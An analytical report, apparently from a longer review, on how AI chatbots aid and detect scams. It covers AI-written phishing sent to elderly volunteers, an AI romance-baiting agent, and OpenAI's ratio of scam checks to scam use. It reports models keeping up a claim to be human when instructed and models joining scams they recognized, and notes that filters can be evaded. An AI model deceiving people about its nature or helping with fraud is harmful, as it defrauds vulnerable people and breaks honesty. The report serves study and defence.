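*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a test, run with Reuters journalists, in which 108 older volunteers in California were sent phishing emails written by chatbots. Phishing messages try to trick the reader into opening a harmful link or giving away information. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails, and each received one to three. Twelve of them (11%) clicked a link in at least one of the 268 emails.

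The 91 emails written by Meta's AI drew eight clicks, while the 33 written by OpenAI's GPT drew none. These numbers are too small to rank the models. The study also had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people, but not that it works better than phishing written by humans. The volunteers may have been more cautious than usual because they knew they were in a study. Someone who clicks on a link may also still not hand over money.

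The experiment by Gressel and colleagues did compare AI with people, and it more closely resembled a romance-baiting scam. Twenty-two volunteers messaged two partners on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both were human, but one was an AI agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and OpenAI's GPT-4o for tasks such as summarizing earlier chats. The agent split long replies into short bursts, added small typos, waited before answering and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. Both partners followed a seven-day plan drawn from real scam playbooks, though they kept the chats platonic.

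On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent succeeded with 46% of the volunteers and the human partners with 18%, a difference of about six people. Volunteers sent the AI agent 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive". They also trusted it more on the combined trust score (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance if there were no real difference).

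The result is impressive, but it has limits as a guide to scam centers. The human partners came from a university and had six hours of training. They did not have a scammer's months of practice or a supervisor threatening them with an electric baton. The AI and human partners recommended different apps, which may have affected the result. The researchers also told volunteers to keep talking, whereas real targets can stop replying. Finally, the study compared AI with people, but the usual worker in a scam center is a person using AI.

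It does suggest that one technical obstacle is small. Chatbot developers train their models to admit to being AI, but a single instruction to keep pretending to be human overrode this training. The researchers gave that instruction to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then asked questions such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the models admitted to being AI. Those models are now well behind the best available, so current ones could probably keep up a week of convincing friendly chat easily.

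### Why people still do the work

Scam centers had not fully automated their scams when Gressel and colleagues finished their interviews. Insiders described automated first contact, but none reported a scam in which AI handled all of the trust-building. The main reason was that trafficked labor still cost less than API access.

Centers also kept the final stage, taking the money, for their best people. In one Myanmar operation of about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding targets and winning their trust, then handed them over to senior staff. Insiders considered the final stage too important to entrust to software, since one mistake could waste weeks of work. "Date Bait" followed a similar pattern a few months later, with a chatbot handling the first stage and human mentors collecting payments.

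In Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), Ari Redbord of TRM Labs imagines millions of AI agents defrauding people around the clock, so that "maybe you don't need human scammers anymore". That is a forecast, and TRM Labs' claim that scammers have already moved victim conversations from scripted humans to AI chat goes further than the interviews or OpenAI's cases support. But insiders named the price of AI, rather than its ability, as the barrier. Gressel and colleagues expect falling API prices and continued raids on compounds to weaken that barrier, with a person still making the final request for money.

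## Does ChatGPT protect more people than it helps to defraud?

ChatGPT can help scammers write to their targets and help those targets recognize the scam. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI gave a "current estimate" that people used ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers used it for scams. Because "up to" makes three the maximum, a true ratio of two, or even one, would also fit the estimate.

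### One estimate, three wordings

OpenAI published the estimate in three places within about two weeks and worded it differently each time. The October report compares how often ChatGPT is used to detect scams and to commit them, without naming a unit. In his talk on 1 October, Jack Stubbs compared "interactions", with up to three times as many for detecting scams as for committing them. He then restated this "in more accessible terms", saying that for every attempt by a scammer to misuse ChatGPT, three people use it to protect themselves. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, a newsletter from the week before, gives only the version that counts people and leaves out "up to".

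If OpenAI counted interactions, as Stubbs first said, "three people" doesn't follow from the count, because some people may use ChatGPT far more than others. Someone worried about a text message may ask about it once or twice, while a scam worker may send dozens of requests a day.

The newsletter also gives the only absolute number, around 15 million messages a month worldwide for scam checks, in which users ask ChatGPT whether a message, call or offer is a scam.

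OpenAI published no method with any of the three versions. Stubbs said only that the estimate came from analysis over "the last couple of weeks". Outsiders can't tell how OpenAI identified scam checks and scammers' requests, or whether it allowed for scammers it had failed to detect.

### What 15 million checks would imply

If OpenAI counted both scam checks and scammers' use in messages, 15 million messages for scam checks would imply at least 5 million from scammers, because the ratio is at most three to one.

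If OpenAI counted only the scam use it had detected, actual scam use would be even higher. The table starts from the most favorable ratio, three, and shows how quickly it falls.

| Share of scam use detected | Actual scam messages a month | Scam-check messages per scam message |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 million | 3 |
| Half | 10 million | 1.5 |
| A third | 15 million | 1 |
| A tenth | 50 million | 0.3 |

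The table is only an illustration. OpenAI may already have corrected for undetected scams, for example by sampling all of ChatGPT's traffic, in which case the table would correct for them twice. OpenAI may also have missed some checks, such as when a user describes an odd job offer without calling it a scam.

Still, there is reason to think much scam use goes undetected. Most of it falls in the gray zone, where a single request looks innocent. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through OpenAI's Moderation API, a filter developers can use to catch harmful text. It flagged fewer than a fifth of them, and every flag was a mistake triggered by a harmless remark. OpenAI's investigators look for patterns across whole accounts, so they should do better than this filter, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

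The size of the industry also suggests that 5 million is low. At 50 requests a day, or 1,500 a month, about 3,300 workers could produce the whole 5 million. If a tenth of the 220,000 forced scam workers in the UN's 2023 estimate for Myanmar and Cambodia used ChatGPT at that rate, they would send 33 million requests a month, more than twice the number for scam checks. This calculation shows only that a ratio below one is plausible, because the 50 requests are an assumption and the UN estimate is old and rough.

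OpenAI's estimate also refers to ChatGPT, so read literally, it leaves out software that uses OpenAI's models through the API, including the translation tools and automated chatbots that scam centers have used.

### What a count of messages leaves out

Even a perfect count would treat a scammer's request and a scam check as equal, though they rarely are. A scammer can send one text message written by ChatGPT to thousands of phones, as one Cambodian network did with American numbers. DVB reported that Koorimannil alone targeted some 50,000 people in a month. A scam check normally protects one person, or perhaps a few if that person warns friends.

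Many checks also concern messages that would have fooled nobody. Someone who asks whether a text is a scam is already suspicious and might have deleted it anyway.

However, even a small share of successful checks could save people a lot of money. OpenAI puts the average loss to an investment scam at $9,000. If one in a thousand of the 15 million messages prevented a loss of that size, users would save $135 million a month. Nobody has measured that share, so the benefit could be far smaller or larger. To measure it, OpenAI would have to find out what users did after ChatGPT answered them.

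### How accurate the checks are

In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu and Butler (2026) imitated an ordinary user who pastes in a message and asks if it looks like a scam. They tested 175,430 scam conversations from screenshots posted on Reddit. GPT-5, the main model behind ChatGPT when OpenAI made its estimate, labeled 18.8% of them "not scam". LLaMA 3.3, an older model from Meta, missed only 6.9%. The Microsoft service that the researchers used to access GPT-5 also blocked another 6,149 conversations for "inappropriate content" such as profanity, so a scammer might escape detection there by swearing.

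The models erred most often on the kinds of scam that scam centers favor. Every model had the most trouble with wrong-number scams, which start with a text supposedly sent to the wrong person, and romance scams were also difficult. Fake notices about parcels or road tolls were much easier because they follow fixed templates and usually contain a link. A friendly opening message may contain nothing suspicious, so a user who checks it early could be falsely reassured.

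The test was harder than real use in some ways. The models had to answer "scam" or "not scam" and could not express doubt or ask what had happened next. The software that extracted text from the screenshots also introduced errors.

In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026), false alarms were a bigger problem than missed scams. The study tested nine models on 2,742 messages that human annotators had labeled as scam, clean or uncertain. With a simple prompt, the best OpenAI model caught 92% of the scams but recognized only 58% of the clean messages. It answered "uncertain" for only 23% of the messages that the annotators had labeled uncertain. About a third of the messages it called scams had been labeled clean or uncertain, though some of the uncertain ones may have been scams.

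A false alarm usually does less harm than a missed scam, since the user can call the bank to check whether the message is real. But people may stop trusting a tool that often flags genuine messages as scams.

Results vary considerably with the model and the data. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), two commercial models scored 97% and 87% at detecting scams, and Google's Gemini wrongly flagged 351 harmless messages. Bartell (2026), in *How Many LLMs Does it Take to Classify a Suspicious Email?*, gave three chatbots the same 2,000 emails six times. ChatGPT processed all of them, but its scores and categories were highly inconsistent. Microsoft's Copilot processed fewer but judged those more reliably.

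These tests used older models than the best ones available now, which probably make fewer mistakes. But the tests are a fair guide to the period OpenAI's estimate covers, and they suggest that ChatGPT caught most scams, though it missed enough that relying on a "not a scam" answer was risky.

### OpenAI's better evidence

OpenAI has a stronger argument than the ratio, which is an estimate with no published method. For every scam operation in the October report, OpenAI's investigators found that ChatGPT had also helped people identify that scam and told them how to stay safe. So at least some people reached by real scams thought to ask ChatGPT about them.

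OpenAI does not say how many people asked about each scam, whether any of them had already paid, or how often ChatGPT gave the wrong answer. The statement would be true even if ChatGPT had given only one correct warning per operation.

The people who most need a warning about scams may be the least likely to ask AI for one. The newsletter cites a September 2025 poll of 1,034 American adults by the firm TrueDot. Older Americans were more worried about scams than adults overall (78% versus 68%) but less likely to have used AI to spot one (16% versus 36%). About two-thirds of each group said they would probably use a free, simple tool.

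OpenAI responded by starting a multi-year program with AARP, the American membership organization for older people. It began with a tutorial in which Stubbs shows how to check a suspicious message with ChatGPT. The program addresses a real gap, but it also brings OpenAI new users. The company has not reported how many people took the training or whether they lost less money afterward.

In December 2025 OpenAI joined the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a nonprofit that brings together governments, police, telecoms and technology companies. According to GASA's *OpenAI Joins the Global Anti-Scam Alliance as Foundation Member*, OpenAI will contribute to research and to the group's global advisory board. Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data* reports that in 2026 the two launched Scam.org, which uses AI to support scam victims in more than 50 languages. Users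 can send details of a scam to GASA, which can pass them to companies and perhaps the police. In Vienna, OpenAI also signed an industry accord against online fraud, which Stubbs hopes will lead to more information sharing.

It would help if more people reported scams. In a GASA survey of 58,900 adults in 42 markets, 9% had lost money to a scam in the past year, but only 3% had reported one to the authorities. Someone who has just asked a chatbot about a suspicious message has the evidence at hand, so that is a good time to ask them to report it.

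### What bans achieve

Stubbs expects a good checking tool to prevent far more harm than banning scammers can. OpenAI's reports give some reason to agree, because scam centers often try to return after a ban and change some of their behavior to avoid detection. When OpenAI banned the Poipet network in 2026, it took unspecified steps to make it harder for the scammers to return. It has not published how many banned scammers come back or how long they stay away.

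A scam center that loses access to ChatGPT can switch to another translation tool and keep messaging its targets. Losing WhatsApp accounts is more disruptive, because scammers need the accounts to reach their targets. In August 2025 Meta announced that WhatsApp had banned more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centers in the first half of the year, some before the centers had started using them.

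That is about 37,000 accounts a day, which is impressive enforcement but also suggests that new accounts are easy to get. Di Girolamo found that the 007TG scam software suite included products for avoiding bans and recovering from them. Customers could buy virtual phone numbers to register accounts, give each account a separate internet address to reduce the risk of a ban, and transfer data out of banned accounts.

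Bans probably work better when companies share information. Tips between OpenAI and Meta started at least three of their investigations, and a phone number or website shared by one company can expose accounts that another would have missed. If several companies act together, the scammers have to replace more than one tool at once.

Neither Meta nor OpenAI has shown that a scam center defrauded fewer people after a ban. The published evidence covers only the number of accounts and the fact that the companies cooperated, so readers can't tell whether a ban disrupted a center for a week or only until the next morning.

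### Do AI companies have enough reason to act?

Critics in the Associated Press (AP) investigation argue that technology companies could do much more to stop scammers but have little legal or commercial reason to. Sascha Meinrath, a telecommunications professor at Penn State University, told the AP that "right now the cost of facilitating scamming is zero". The criticism covers satellite internet and network providers as well as AI companies. The AP found no evidence that any of the companies had broken the law.

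OpenAI and Google replied that they have robust programs to stop scammers from abusing their tools. OpenAI banned three accounts after the AP shared its findings. The bans show that OpenAI acts on outside information, but also that at least three scam-related accounts had stayed open until reporters drew attention to them.

"Zero" is an exaggeration for OpenAI, which pays a team of investigators and gets bad publicity when scammers use its models. It probably earns little from scam centers, since many workers use the free version of ChatGPT. But the critics are right that finding scammers costs money and that companies face few penalties for overlooking them in the United States, where officials have asked companies to cooperate voluntarily. Britain, the European Union, Australia and Singapore have introduced rules that require companies to do more against scams or face fines.

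It is less clear what such rules should require of an AI developer. Di Girolamo suggests checking customers' identities before giving them API access, and having translation services watch for volumes of requests typical of scam centers. Identity checks would make it harder for an anonymous software seller to connect its product to a model, but they would also burden legitimate developers, and a seller with a respectable front company might pass. Using the sellers' software to defraud someone is clearly a crime, but the liability of those who provide it is unclear.

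### Will scammers move out of sight?

OpenAI's enforcement depends on scammers using models that it can monitor. On 6 June 2025, the day after OpenAI's second report of the year, security expert Bruce Schneier predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* that "next year the threat actors will run their AI models locally" (Schneier, 2025). A local model runs on the user's own computers, so its developer can't see the requests or answers and has no account to ban.

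That general move had not happened on schedule, as far as anyone outside the scam centers can tell. In 2026 OpenAI was still finding Cambodian networks on ChatGPT, including the one in Poipet. The scam software Di Girolamo examined also sent requests to models over the internet.

OpenAI's cases are weak evidence against Schneier, though, because the company can't see scammers who have stopped using its models. Di Girolamo's findings are more useful because C4ADS inspected the software directly, but they cover only a few products and end in late 2025. Customers of CloudSeven, the 007TG monitoring tool, could also avoid detection by OpenAI if they switched to another company's model, and they wouldn't have to run anything locally. In its October report, OpenAI described hackers who used ChatGPT for phishing and also asked how to automate more of the work with the Chinese model DeepSeek.

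Scammers who want to leave ChatGPT now have capable alternatives. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) describes a test in which AI models played both buyer and seller in a marketplace scam, with the seller asking for an up-front fee of $35 or $70. Eight of the ten current models played the seller when asked, and models that recognized the scam sometimes took part anyway. DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Nemotron each cost the seller less than half a cent per successful payment. All four families include downloadable models, so a scam center with suitable hardware could run one itself.

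The buyers were also AI models, so the test doesn't measure how many real people would pay. A short marketplace chat is also much simpler than weeks of romance-baiting. But the low cost and the compliance of most models each remove a reason for scammers to stay with ChatGPT. They may still stay for a while out of habit, convenience or the fear of Chinese surveillance that insiders described to Gressel and colleagues.

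If scammers do leave ChatGPT, OpenAI's ratio will improve because ChatGPT will handle fewer requests from them while other users keep checking suspicious messages. The estimate could rise from three to one to ten to one even if just as many people lost money to scams.
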